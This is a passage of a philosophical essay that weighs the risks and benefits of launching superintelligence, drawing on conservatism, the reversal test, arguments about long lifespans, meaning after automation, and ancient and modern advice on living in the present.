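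In January 2024, H.F. added a note to the post saying that a permanent halt to technological progress no longer seemed realistic. In the note, H.F. did not withdraw the claim that a world without further such progress would be worth having.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to guide the world through its arrival. H.F.'s future includes neither superintelligence nor engineered geniuses. Few people who write about AI defend permanent renunciation, so most of the philosophical support for it comes from people who were writing about other subjects.

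### Reasons to keep what exists

In his 1956 lecture "On Being Conservative", the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described conservatism as a temperament rather than a set of political doctrines. Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024) quotes his account of a person who prefers the familiar to the unknown and "present laughter to utopian bliss". This person is attached to the present but doesn't claim that it is better than every alternative. In an excerpt in *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, Oakeshott expresses the attitude as "Stay with me because I am attached to you".

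The blog post *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d* (2009) reproduces the practical rules Oakeshott drew from this temperament. He thought an innovation brings certain loss and only possible gain, so whoever proposes it must show that it will probably do more good than harm. Andreessen instead places that burden on anyone who wants delay. Oakeshott preferred changes that grow out of existing circumstances, repair a particular defect and come slowly enough for people to see the results and adjust. Unlike a malaria vaccine, superintelligence fits these rules badly, because its supporters hope to improve almost everything at once and within a few years.

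The rules work best where people can keep what they have by leaving it alone. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart is certain to lose what she has even if nothing changes, so in her case the burden of proof falls less heavily on those who want change.

Oakeshott also considered how people get through changes they can't avoid. *The Great Eternal Now* (2013) quotes a passage in which he calls change a threat to identity and says people cope by holding on to whatever is still familiar. When the Masai had to leave their old country for a reserve in Kenya, they gave the new hills and rivers the names of the old ones. Holding on to the familiar is harder when everything changes at once. Someone who loses her job can rely on her town and her church, but not if those are changing just as fast.

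The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen developed this attitude into a more exact view, value conservatism. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) separates two reasons for keeping a valuable thing when a better one could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, call these particular and personal value. They illustrate particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its irreplaceable material to carve a better one. Cohen would keep *David*, because anyone who agreed to the exchange would be treating the statue as a mere container for beauty. Personal value comes from a thing's relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it.

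Cohen thought both reasons apply to human beings. He found it ghastly to imagine a man steadily replacing his own flesh with perfect artificial parts. He would hesitate to use genetic engineering to remove envy, and he wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, because they belong to the creatures people cherish. He accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, though he thought people should still regret the loss.

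This adds something missing from the utilitarian reply to Matthew Barnett, who asked why a civilisation of AIs would be worse than a human one. For Cohen, it wouldn't have to be worse. We have one reason to keep human civilisation because it already exists, and another because it is ours.

Other philosophers explain the same intuitions with less unusual theories. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants the best outcome can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. *David* has a long history, so the better statue might not be better overall. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and suffer when they lose them. If attachment is the main reason to keep the present way of life, that reason is strongest for people who have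 lived it. Children who grow up with AI teachers may become just as attached to them. Attachment is a reason to change slowly, but it gives little support to a ban lasting 10,000 years.

### The reversal test

People often prefer what they have simply because they have it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the more reliable service. It is unlikely that each group happened to have the service that suited it.

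Bostrom and Ord call this *status quo bias* when the preference is a mistake, and they propose a test for it. They apply it mainly to drugs or genetic changes that would make people more intelligent, but it works for lifespan too:

1. Someone says that it would be bad if people lived much longer in good health.
2. Ask her whether it would be good if they lived shorter lives.
3. If she says no, she thinks that a change in either direction would make things worse, so the present length must be better than anything near it.
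4. Ask her why. If she has no good answer, she probably prefers the present length only because it is the present one.

The reasoning is that a quantity such as lifespan could take many values, and only a few of them can be better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, came close to applying this test to its own view. It suggested that a life might lose some of its worth if its end were too far off, and wondered whether people already lived too long. It then said that it wouldn't want to shorten lives, but also that the present length wasn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse than present ones, it still needs to give a convincing argument for that.

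Some reasonable arguments pass the test. Evolution may have set a quantity at the right level, as it probably has for heart size relative to the body. But evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, and these needn't give them good lives. The disruption from a change may also outweigh its benefits. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes and doorways for no obvious benefit. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, but people would go through that disruption once, and the benefit would be permanent. Someone may also fear unknown harms, though there could be unknown benefits too. Or she may think a greatly altered person would no longer be the same person. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

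They add a second test that takes all these answers into account at once. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by ten years, and a safe drug slows ageing by just enough to make up for it. Most people would take the drug. Decades later the pollution clears, and anyone still taking the drug can expect ten extra years. Hardly anyone would deliberately give up those years, for example by starting to smoke. If people should keep them, it is hard to see why they shouldn't take the drug when there was never any pollution.

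This is a strong argument for modestly longer lives. It is weaker for a jump from about 73 years to 1,400, because such a wide range is more likely to contain a best lifespan. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. The argument also assumes a safe drug and does not establish how great a risk of extinction people should accept to get one.

### Quantities and particular things

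A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a cleverer child or a less clever one. She refuses both because she would lose him, and no difference in intelligence could make up for that. Under the reversal test, she would have to explain why her son's intelligence is ideal, though she doesn't think it is. In the same way, someone can refuse both a better and a worse replacement for human life without claiming that human life is the best kind possible.

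Bostrom and Ord allow that attachment may explain some choices without any mistake. In one study, about 90% of students kept whichever gift researchers had given them, a mug or a chocolate bar, perhaps because they had grown fond of it. But Bostrom and Ord say that an ethical judgement must reflect more than what someone likes. Cohen argues, however, that a thing's existence can itself be an ethical reason to keep it. Anyone who accepts this can resist the reversal test when a change would replace one thing with another.

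But life extension doesn't replace anyone, so the mother can refuse to exchange her son and still want him to live to 150. Pugh and colleagues argue that value conservatives should often welcome longer lives, because ageing destroys things that people value, such as memory, hearing and eventually the person. They compare treatments for ageing to replacing worn stone on an old building. They also see nothing special about seventy years, since average lifespans reached that length only very recently.

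This is a serious problem for anyone who defends H.F.'s world on Cohen's grounds. That world preserves the human life cycle for 10,000 years, but nobody in it lives for more than about a hundred. A conservative has to decide whether the life cycle or the people living it matter more to her, though Cohen seems to have cared about both.

He also accepted some change. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford, one of his examples, to keep its character without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues note that the college has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still recognisably All Souls. A glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would change that character. They think human beings have changed in the same way as the college, since average scores on intelligence tests have risen over several generations without anyone regretting it. A medicine that added a year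 or two of health each decade would be like the plumbing. A superintelligence that transformed medicine, work and government in the same few years would be more like the tower, even if the results were good, because a conservative of this kind cares as much about the speed of a change as about its outcome.

### Can a life be too long?

The best-known answer to the reversal test for lifespan is "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote before the test existed. It discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, and she no longer cares about anyone. She refuses another dose and dies.

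Williams thought that people have reason to go on living as long as they have what he called *categorical desires*, such as the wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, so he didn't think that death is good for most people. The wish for supper isn't a categorical desire, because a person wants supper only if she is going to be alive this evening. Williams argued that in an endless life categorical desires must eventually run out. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could interest a woman like her has already happened. If her character changes enough to give her new interests, it isn't clear why the present Elina should look forward to the life of the person she becomes.

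The argument has weaknesses. People don't tire of music or of their friends merely because they have enjoyed them before. They also change gradually over an ordinary life, and few seventy-year-olds regret losing the ambitions they had at ten. Moreover, Williams was writing about immortality, whereas in Bostrom's model people still die of accidents and live 1,400 more years on average. About four in five would live for at least the 300 years that exhausted Elina, but anyone who became equally bored could refuse further treatment, as she did. Boredom would then limit the value of a long life without making it worse than a short one.

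A stricter limit comes from what Bostrom calls the *full cup* view. On this view, a person who dies before about seventy has missed something, but someone who lives much longer gains little, because the cup is already full. This differs from the idea in medical ethics that everyone deserves a normal span, because the normal span would grow if people commonly lived to 500, while the size of the cup would not change.

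Under the full cup view, superintelligence should come considerably later, because most of the years it could add to people's lives would be worth little. A better quality of life would still count. The young would have a great deal to lose, since a failed launch could kill them before they had the seventy years that the old have already had. A prioritarian would give the interests of the young extra weight because they might miss out on those years.

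Suppose a thirty-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before her seventieth birthday without superintelligence, and a little over 39 with it. If years after seventy count for nothing, she should accept a risk of at most about 6% to have superintelligence now rather than never. If it also made her life twice as good, she could accept a risk of up to 53%. Her answer would depend almost entirely on how much better she expected life to be.

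Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Many old people today are ill, lonely or in pain, so another ten years may not appeal to them. Those years could still be worth having for a healthy ninety-year-old whose friends were healthy too. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of their next year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would part with a month or less. The relatives and others who might have to decide for them underestimated how much they valued the time, and patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

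The study is good evidence against the idea that people have had enough of life by seventy, because its patients were old and sick and still wanted the time they had left. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a person's nine-hundredth year, since nobody has lived long enough to judge that.

### How much reason for haste remains

All these views affect how much risk people alive today should accept. The table applies Bostrom's now-or-never condition to each view, assuming people would otherwise live 40 more years. The last column shows how long it is best to wait under his timing model if the risk starts at 50% and safety research lowers it by 5% a year.

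| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, as good as now | 97% | 8.8 years |
| 1,400 more years, half as good | 94% | 9.4 years |
| The same hazard, but everyone stops after 300 years | 85% | 11.4 years |
| 60 more years, as good as now | 33% | 30 years |
| 60 more years, a tenth less good | 26% | 35 years |
| 40 more years, a quarter better | 20% | 40 years |
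| 40 more years, as good as now | 0% | never launch |

The case for launching superintelligence soon depends much more on very long lives than on better ones. If medicine can give people only 20 extra years, they should wait about 30 years rather than 8.8 to make the launch safer. If a launch would make life neither longer nor better, no risk is worth taking. Someone who expects little from superintelligence can therefore reject it without being unusually cautious.

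Tedium makes little difference in the model, because even if everyone had had enough of life after three centuries, that would still be far longer than 40 years. Losing half of what makes life good also hardly matters if people have 35 times as much life. Many people would find this absurd. They might not give up their marriage, their trade and their town for any number of centuries half as good. If so, they object to adding up years at all, and a more cautious estimate of *q*₁, the quality of life after the launch, wouldn't account for that objection.

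### What the present contains

H.F.'s proposal sounds best to someone whose life is going well. Oakeshott saw this about his own temperament. In *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, he says that the wish to keep things as they are will be weak or absent where the present offers little to enjoy, and strongest in people with much to enjoy and an evident risk of losing it. That may describe a retired teacher in Denmark, but probably not a farmer who has lost two children to malaria.

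The present also includes injustices. A reader of the 2009 blog post objected that conservatives had resisted abolishing slavery and giving women the vote, and the blogger agreed that nobody should oppose a change that careful thought shows to be just. Cohen went further, holding that justice always overrides the bias towards existing things. If advanced AI were the only way to end severe poverty, he could hardly have defended a ban by pointing to the value of present life.

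But most of the worst things about the present could end without changing the rest of human life. People could get rid of malaria and extreme poverty and still grow up, work, have children and die at ninety. Ordinary medicine and money from richer countries can do much of this, as they already have in many places. The argument from suffering is therefore a reason not to keep the present exactly as it is, but it counts against renouncing AGI only if AGI would relieve the suffering much sooner than anything else could and its owners would let the poor have the benefits.

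Catastrophic risk is a harder problem for H.F. because the risk accumulates over 10,000 years. At the background risk of 0.1% a year in Binder's example, the world's chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 22,000. If nature were the only danger, the chance would be about 90% at Ord's limit of one in a thousand per century. For even a 50% chance, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.007%, but Bostrom expects it to rise as people develop other powerful technologies.

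To last 10,000 years, H.F.'s world would therefore have to be much safer than the present one. People would need to bring nuclear weapons and engineered diseases under lasting control without AGI. They might manage it with inspections, clean indoor air and better politics, but those would themselves be large changes to the way people live now.

### Meaning when machines can do the work

Much of what people want to keep is the feeling of being needed. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) examines what people would lose if AI took their jobs, and describes a common reply from philosophers who aren't worried. John Danaher argues that people can find skill, company, status and a way to contribute in hobbies and voluntary work, and that most would do so if they didn't have to earn a living. He thinks paid work is, on the whole, bad for people.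 Mark Coeckelbergh adds that if jobs were all that mattered, everyone should smoke more, since illness creates jobs.

Scripter accepts that there are many other sources of meaning but denies that they make up for the loss, because what matters to a person depends on her history and on the people around her. If a machine can now translate jokes better than an interpreter who has spent thirty years learning to translate them from Japanese into English, she can take up gardening and may come to love it, but gardening won't continue the life she has been building. This is close to Cohen's argument about the statue, in that a new source of meaning may be as good as the old one and still not replace it.

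His argument concerns the period when many people have lost their jobs and many others still have theirs. It doesn't show that later generations would lead empty lives, since a child who never expects to have a job won't build her life around one. Retired people often live well without work, but most of them had careers to look back on and stopped working at about the same age as their friends.

The long-term worry is that machines will also take over activities outside work. According to Scripter, Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) and an earlier one by Danaher are both about how people would live if almost nothing they did were necessary. A man who runs to stay healthy would not need to if a pill worked better. A mother might teach her daughter to read, knowing that a machine would do it faster. Bostrom considers several things that might still keep people busy, including new desires,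 ambitious social projects and competition for status. Competition is the most dependable of these because only one runner can win a race, however rich everyone becomes.

Chess is an encouraging example, because people still study the game, play it and admire its champions about twenty years after programs overtook the best players. But nobody depends on the outcome of a chess game, whereas a nurse wants her patients to recover. If a machine would look after them better, she can't keep doing the work for their sake, and if she keeps doing it for her own, it is no longer the same work. People who find meaning in play would probably adapt to such a world more easily than people who find it in being useful.

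How much people suffer from this depends partly on how quickly AI takes over their work. If careers last forty years and workers are spread evenly across those ages, a complete takeover of an occupation in three years would leave time for only about one worker in thirteen to retire. The rest would lose their work partway through a career. Over twenty years, half would retire, and young people would have time to choose something else. The interpreter, at fifty-five, would probably retire before the takeover was complete.

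## The case for living in the present

The interpreter could spend her last years at work translating instead of wondering when a machine will replace her. Philosophers recommended something like this long before anyone imagined such a machine. Their advice concerned what a person cares about and attends to from day to day, not whether human life should stay as it is, so someone who welcomes advanced AI can take it as easily as someone who dreads it.

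### Putting life off

Epicurus, in *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of short maxims from the school he founded in Athens around 300 BC, tells his reader that nobody is born twice and that "you, although you are not master of tomorrow, are postponing your happiness". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each person lives once, for a limited time.
2. Nobody can be sure of tomorrow.
3. What a person needs in order to be happy is mostly within reach today.
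4. So someone who puts happiness off may lose it altogether, and gains nothing by waiting.

The argument depends on the third premise, which the maxim leaves out. Epicureans defended this premise by sorting desires. Food, drink and warmth are necessary and usually easy to get. Wealth, fame and power are unnecessary, and people who want them always want more, so their satisfaction stays in the future. But a woman in constant pain can't be happy today merely by wanting less, and waiting for a better treatment may be what she should do. Epicurus answered that intense pain is brief and lasting pain is slight, but chronic nerve disease can cause pain that is both intense and lasting.

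Seneca, a Roman statesman and philosopher of the first century AD, made a similar complaint in his essay *On the Shortness of Life*. He wrote that men plan to start living when they retire at fifty or sixty, though nobody has promised them they will live that long, and that they guard their money but give their time to anyone who asks. As a Stoic, he thought happiness came from acting well, not from pleasure. If he was right, the third premise holds even for people with bad luck, because even the woman in pain can treat her nurse kindly this afternoon. But the reader then also has to believe that acting well is enough for happiness.

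The French philosopher Hadot, in *The Present Alone Is Our Happiness*, finds the same change of attitude in both schools. People expect to be happy when they reach some goal, so in the meantime they only hope to live. He recommends treating each moment as if it were both the first and the last. A man who imagines he is seeing his street for the last time will look at it properly, and if he imagines he is seeing it for the first time, he may also be surprised by it. Seneca suggested saying "I have lived" at bedtime and treating the next morning as a bonus.

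Advanced AI gives people a new reason to put life off. Someone who expects centuries of good health after a successful launch may willingly spend a decade in misery to get there. Epicurus would have disagreed with that choice. In a letter that Diogenes Laertius preserved in *Vitae philosophorum*, he says that a wise person prefers the most pleasant time to the longest, just as a sensible eater prefers the more pleasant dish to the larger one.

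That comparison is a good reason not to trade a happy life for a longer and duller one, but not a reason to refuse extra years that are just as good. Epicurus also made the stronger claim that someone whose mind is at peace would get no more pleasure from endless time than from a limited time. If that were true, a contented person would gain nothing from Bostrom's 1,400 years and should accept no risk to get them. But a contented girl who died at ten would also have lost nothing, which hardly anyone believes.

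### Activities that nobody can finish

In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Setiya (2014) starts with people who get what they want. He imagines a scientist who solves one problem after another and begins to wonder what her work amounts to. She hasn't failed, and she still thinks the work is worth doing. Immortality wouldn't help her, since it would only give her more problems to solve.

Setiya traces her trouble to the kind of activity she cares about. *Telic* activities, such as walking home or proving a theorem, aim at a finishing point. *Atelic* ones, such as going for a walk or being with friends, have none and are complete at every moment. A person can stop walking, but there is no stage at which she has got all the walking done. His argument has five steps:

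1. A telic activity gives someone a purpose only until she completes it.
2. By pursuing it successfully, she removes from her life something that gave it meaning.
3. If everything she cares about most is telic, she is always using up what she lives for.
4. Nobody can use up an atelic activity, and anyone engaged in one already has what she wants from it.
5. So some of the activities that matter most to her should be atelic.

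He compares a wholly telic life to making friends in order to say goodbye to them.

Setiya's main example is John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, whose father had raised him to reform society. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at once, and realised that he wouldn't. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, because he could imagine people still enjoying poetry after they had ended the worst evils. Setiya thinks Mill had cared about nothing that would still matter once his reforms succeeded.

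Mill's question applies to the hopes people have for superintelligence. Suppose it cured every disease and ended poverty next year. People who had lived only to solve such problems would be in Mill's position, while those who also loved music or their friends would still have plenty to do. A machine can also finish a telic task for someone. If the interpreter works only so that translations will exist, a faster machine leaves her nothing to do, but if she also likes moving between two languages, she still has part of her reason to work.

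Setiya advises reversing the usual order of reasons. Two friends who meet to build a matchstick model could think of themselves as building it in order to meet. A student can write an essay to give herself an occasion to study Aristotle. People can also look back with pleasure at what they have completed, which Setiya counts as atelic because looking back has no end point. But that suggestion weakens his second premise. If a doctor who helped rid a district of malaria can draw satisfaction from it for thirty years, finishing the job didn't remove it from her life.

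He accepts that results matter. Patients would have reason to worry about a surgeon who operated mainly for the sake of operating. He also accepts that telic aims can be valuable in themselves, but thinks it is a mistake to let them dominate. He doesn't expect his advice to cure the fear of death or regret about paths not taken, and he admits that nobody can simply decide what to care about. He distinguishes his advice from *mindfulness*, the practice of paying deliberate attention to present experience. A man who strolls along the river every evening, lost in thought, may value the stroll for its own sake without attending to it.

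### The plague and the bomb

Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, wrote for people who had learned three years earlier that one bomb could destroy a city. C. S. Lewis was a literary scholar and a Christian writer, and an admirer has since posted his essay online for people who worry about AI. He was tempted, he wrote, to tell anyone who asked how to live in an atomic age to live as people would have done when plague visited London almost every year, or when Vikings might land on any night. His reasoning is simple:

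1. Everyone who fears the bomb was already going to die, and many of them were going to die painfully.
2. People have always had to get on with their lives under threats of this kind.
3. The bomb adds one more threat.
4. So people should go on with sensible human activities, such as teaching, praying, bathing the children and playing darts with friends.

A new danger can still be important even if the first premise is true. In Bostrom's simple model, someone with 40 years left on average would have about 29 if AI added a 1% risk of death each year. Those eleven years are well worth protecting. But Lewis was writing about what people should do with their evenings, and a father doesn't get any of those years back by brooding about AI while he bathes his children.

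Lewis expected readers to object that the bomb might end civilisation as well as their own lives. He replied that civilisation will end anyway, because the sun will die and the universe will run down. A commenter on the online copy answers that being wiped out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference. The commenter is plainly right, because Lewis's reasoning would also excuse burning a library on the grounds that paper eventually rots. Lewis partly concedes the point when he says that passengers on a ship that must sink some day would still care to hear that the boiler might explode now.

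Most of the essay is about religion. Lewis argues that if nature is all there is, then love, music and moral standards are accidents of moving atoms, and a person who keeps this in mind can't enjoy life wholeheartedly or defy the universe consistently. He concludes that human beings are spirits who come from somewhere else. A reader can reject all this and still accept his practical advice, since the comparison with the plague doesn't depend on it.

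His closing remarks are more useful to people making decisions about AI. He thought that nothing is more likely to destroy a nation than a determination to survive at all costs, and that survival is worth having only by honourable and merciful means. In Grace's weapon game, a government that would do anything to avoid losing to its rival will keep building even when the danger is great enough that both sides would otherwise stop.

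### What faster technology adds

A young accountant today will very probably reach sixty, but she has little idea what the world will be like by then. Seneca's reader couldn't be sure of living that long, though he could expect Rome to be much the same if he did. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa separates this kind of change into three processes: machines work faster; jobs, habits and knowledge go out of date sooner; and people crowd more into each day.

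The last of these is puzzling because faster machines ought to leave people with more time. Rosa's explanation is that the number of tasks grows faster than the speed of doing them. Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to write and an email takes five. Someone who used to write ten letters a day and now writes 40 emails has gone from spending 100 minutes a day on them to spending 200. AI could easily have the same effect. If it cut the time needed for a report by nine-tenths and managers responded by asking for twenty times as many, their staff would spend twice as long on reports. It is hard for anyone to opt out, because a firm or worker that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

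Rosa calls the second process a contraction of the present, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. By "the present" he means the period over which people can rely on their experience to predict what will happen. As this period gets shorter, putting off enjoyment becomes riskier. If there is a 1% chance each year that something will make a hoped-for pleasure impossible, the pleasure has an 82% chance of still being possible after twenty years. At 5% a year, the chance is 36%. Rapid change will create new pleasures too, but Epicurus argued that people shouldn't make their happiness depend on them.

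Rosa also thinks that people hurry because they are going to die, and living twice as fast might seem to fit two lives into one. He argues that hurrying doesn't achieve this because the things a person could do multiply faster than she can do them, so she misses a larger share each year. A much longer life wouldn't solve this problem if the choices kept multiplying.

Even so, Rosa doesn't recommend slowness for its own sake. In *Resonance* (2016), he argues that people lack moments in which something outside them moves them, they respond, and they come away changed. This may happen in a choir, on a mountain or in a long conversation. People can't produce such moments on demand, but they can leave room for them. Rosa doubts that individuals can do much alone while the economy has to keep growing to stay stable, so he also favours political changes such as a basic income.

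In lectures he gave in 1951, the philosopher Martin Heidegger told his students that the most thought-provoking thing about their time was that people were still not thinking (Thomson, 2025). Thomson applies this to AI in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*. He argues that the demand to act before it is too late makes it harder to ask how technology is changing the people who use it, and he thinks they need to step back from that demand at least briefly.

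In a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch, Heidegger called his own answer *Gelassenheit*, or *releasement*, which means using devices without letting them rule one's life. He thought attacking technology blindly would be foolish, since everyone depends on it, and that people should accept devices as useful but be able to put them down at any time. He also contrasted calculative thinking, which is about how to get results, with meditative thinking, which is about what the results are for. Bostrom's search for the best launch date is an example of calculative thinking.

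Someone who took this advice might use an AI system to plan a holiday and then leave it switched off while away. A doctor might make each diagnosis herself before checking it with AI, so that she could still manage without it. The advice works less well when people can't avoid AI. A man whose bank and employer deal with him only through AI can't stop using it, however free he feels inwardly. If a developer launched a dangerous superintelligence, it could kill even people who had never used a computer.

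### What the studies found

Most of these writers assume that people are happier when they keep their minds on what they are doing. *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) tested this with an iPhone app that contacted volunteers at random moments of the day. The volunteers rated how they felt from 0 to 100, reported what they were doing, and said whether they were thinking about something else. The analysis covered 2,250 adults with an average age of 34, about three-quarters of them in the United States. Each answered about eight times on average.

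Their minds were wandering 46.9% of the time, and at least 30% of the time during every activity except making love. People whose minds were wandering were 8.8 points less happy on average, and some difference appeared even during the activities they enjoyed least. Where their thoughts had gone mattered a great deal:

| What they were thinking about | Share of mind-wandering | Happiness compared with thinking about the present activity |
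|---|---|---|
| Something pleasant | 42.5% | 0.5 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Something neutral | 31% | 7.2 points lower |
| Something unpleasant | 26.5% | 23.9 points lower |

If one multiplies each difference by its share, unpleasant thoughts account for more than 70% of the gap and pleasant ones for almost none. So this is better evidence against worrying than against daydreaming. Even if wandering thoughts caused the whole gap, a person whose mind never wandered would be only about four points happier overall.

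People's thoughts still predicted their happiness better than their activities did. Mind-wandering accounted for 10.8% of the variation in a person's happiness from moment to moment, while what they were doing accounted for 4.6%.

It is harder to tell whether mind-wandering causes unhappiness or unhappiness causes mind-wandering. Killingsworth and Gilbert compared each answer with the ones before and after it. Volunteers were about one point less happy if their minds had been wandering at the previous prompt, but their happiness had no significant link with wandering at the next one. Killingsworth and Gilbert concluded that wandering was generally the cause. However, the one-point drop is only about an eighth of the difference linked to wandering at the same prompt, and the margins of error for the previous-prompt and next-prompt estimates overlap. In another phone study, *Mind-wandering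 and negative mood* (2013), Poerio, Totterdell and Miles found that sadness tended to come before mind-wandering. Wandering led to a worse mood later only when the thoughts were negative.

The volunteers had chosen to join a project about tracking happiness, and they owned iPhones when few people did, so they may not resemble everyone else. The main question was whether they were thinking about something *other than* what they were doing. People who quote the study tend to miss that thinking about the future doesn't always fit that description. A woman who sits down to plan her savings for 2050 is thinking about what she is doing.

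Trials that teach people to attend to the present give better evidence about cause because researchers assign participants at random. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (Goyal et al., 2014) combined 47 trials with 3,515 participants, many of whom had some illness. After about eight weeks of mindfulness training, anxiety had fallen by 0.38 standard deviations more than in comparison groups that received similar time and attention, so the average meditator did better than about 65% of the comparison group. Three to six months later, the advantage had shrunk to 0.22 standard deviations, or about 59%. The trials gave no evidence that meditation works better than exercise, medication or other therapies.

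A larger review by Galante and colleagues (2021), covering 136 trials outside clinics, had similar results. The courses usually reduced anxiety and distress compared with doing nothing, but had no clear advantage over other methods designed for the same purpose. Someone who lies awake thinking about AI could therefore reasonably try either meditation or running. These studies don't test Setiya's advice, which concerns what people value rather than how well they concentrate.

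### Later is as good as now

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, held that the mere date of a benefit gives no reason to prefer it. A year of health at sixty should count for as much as one at thirty, apart from the chance of not living to enjoy it. Philosophers call this *temporal neutrality*. If living in the present means caring more about today simply because it is today, Sidgwick would call it a mistake.

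In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit made such a preference look strange by imagining a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Monday or Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Someone who ignores the 2050s only because they are far off is less odd, but she too will have to live through the years she ignores.

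Epicurus and Seneca can accept all this, because the people they criticise keep putting off living, and neutrality counts against that as much as against living for the moment. Neutrality gives a man of thirty no reason to give up an evening with his friends for an equally good one at sixty. If there is a 1% chance each year that he or the friendship won't last, he would be swapping a certain evening for a 74% chance of one. But if an evening of study now would bring him three better evenings later, he should study.

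Setiya's argument doesn't favour one time over another. He wants people to have atelic activities, which don't aim at completion, at seventy as well as at thirty. Similarly, a cook can attend to the supper on the stove without valuing today more than other days.

Parfit also doubted that people are neutral between the past and the future. He imagined waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or is about to have a painful one-hour operation today. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, though this would mean more pain in their lives as a whole. Parfit suspected that we would be better off without this bias, since we could then enjoy looking back as much as looking forward, and growing old would seem less gloomy. Epicureans had practised something similar by recalling past pleasures when they were suffering.

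### If nobody came after us

Lewis thought people could bathe their children and play darts under the threat of the bomb much as they had before. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), suspects that much of this would lose its point if people knew that humanity was about to end. He asks the reader to imagine knowing that she will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. It would make little sense for her to start a long search for a cure for cancer. Scheffler thinks that work on buildings, scholarship and perhaps even reading novels would also lose some of their point, because people understand these activities as parts of a human story that will continue.

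The reader's reaction to the collision might only be grief for her family, who would die in it. So Scheffler takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the whole human race has become infertile but nobody dies early. He expects many people would still sink into apathy. If he is right, it matters to people that strangers will be born after they die, and in some ways this matters more to their daily lives than their own survival.

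Scheffler's cases also bear on Lewis's remark that the universe will run down anyway. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy called Alvy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The audience laughs, but nobody would laugh if the end were due in thirty years, so people evidently treat a distant end differently from a close one.

Scheffler presents his conclusions as conjectures about how people would feel. They also concern cases in which humanity is certain to end, whereas advanced AI only might end it. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to benefit from a cancer drug, the expected benefit of developing it falls by a tenth, which hardly makes the work pointless. Scheffler's description fits much better for someone who puts the chance at 95%, and being told to carry on as usual may not comfort her.

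Some activities would keep most of their point even then. A child with a fever needs someone to sit up with her tonight, whatever happens in 2040. Scheffler accepts that comfort and freedom from pain would still matter to people, but he doubts that they would make up a full life. Setiya's atelic activities might do better, though some would still lose part of their point, since people who study philosophy or sing old songs are usually glad to think that others will do so later.

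Scheffler's argument counts most strongly against the idea that people should enjoy the present and not worry about the future. If much of what they enjoy depends on there being a future, someone who loves teaching the violin has a reason to care whether there will be violinists after her pupils. The same dependence would give her a reason to care about the risks of AI, however long she expects to live.

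### Leaving the decisions to others

Critics call such advice *quietism*, meaning calm acceptance of things one ought to resist. If thoughtful people respond to AI by gardening, those who didn't take the advice will make the decisions, and they may be the most ambitious or the least careful. Plutarch made this complaint about Epicurus in *Non Posse Suaviter Vivi Secundum Epicurum*, where he said that reminding people they are born only once would have the opposite effect from the one Epicurus intended. People would compare their few years with the endless time afterwards, think them worthless, and become "negligent of virtue and action".

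In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad, a recent graduate who works in technology in San Francisco, described the state of mind Plutarch wrote about. Strad was looking for skills that would stay useful, but each one seemed pointless to learn if AI would soon do it better. A shared flat with a one-year lease had prompted similar thoughts, as had climbing, which an injury could end. Strad decided that the real problem was discomfort with the fact that nothing lasts, and began to meditate for twenty minutes a day. The effect was the opposite of what Plutarch predicted. Learning seemed worthwhile again, because AI can't yet do everything and there is time to use a skill in the meantime. Strad also says that people should keep trying to make AI safe without becoming obsessed with it.

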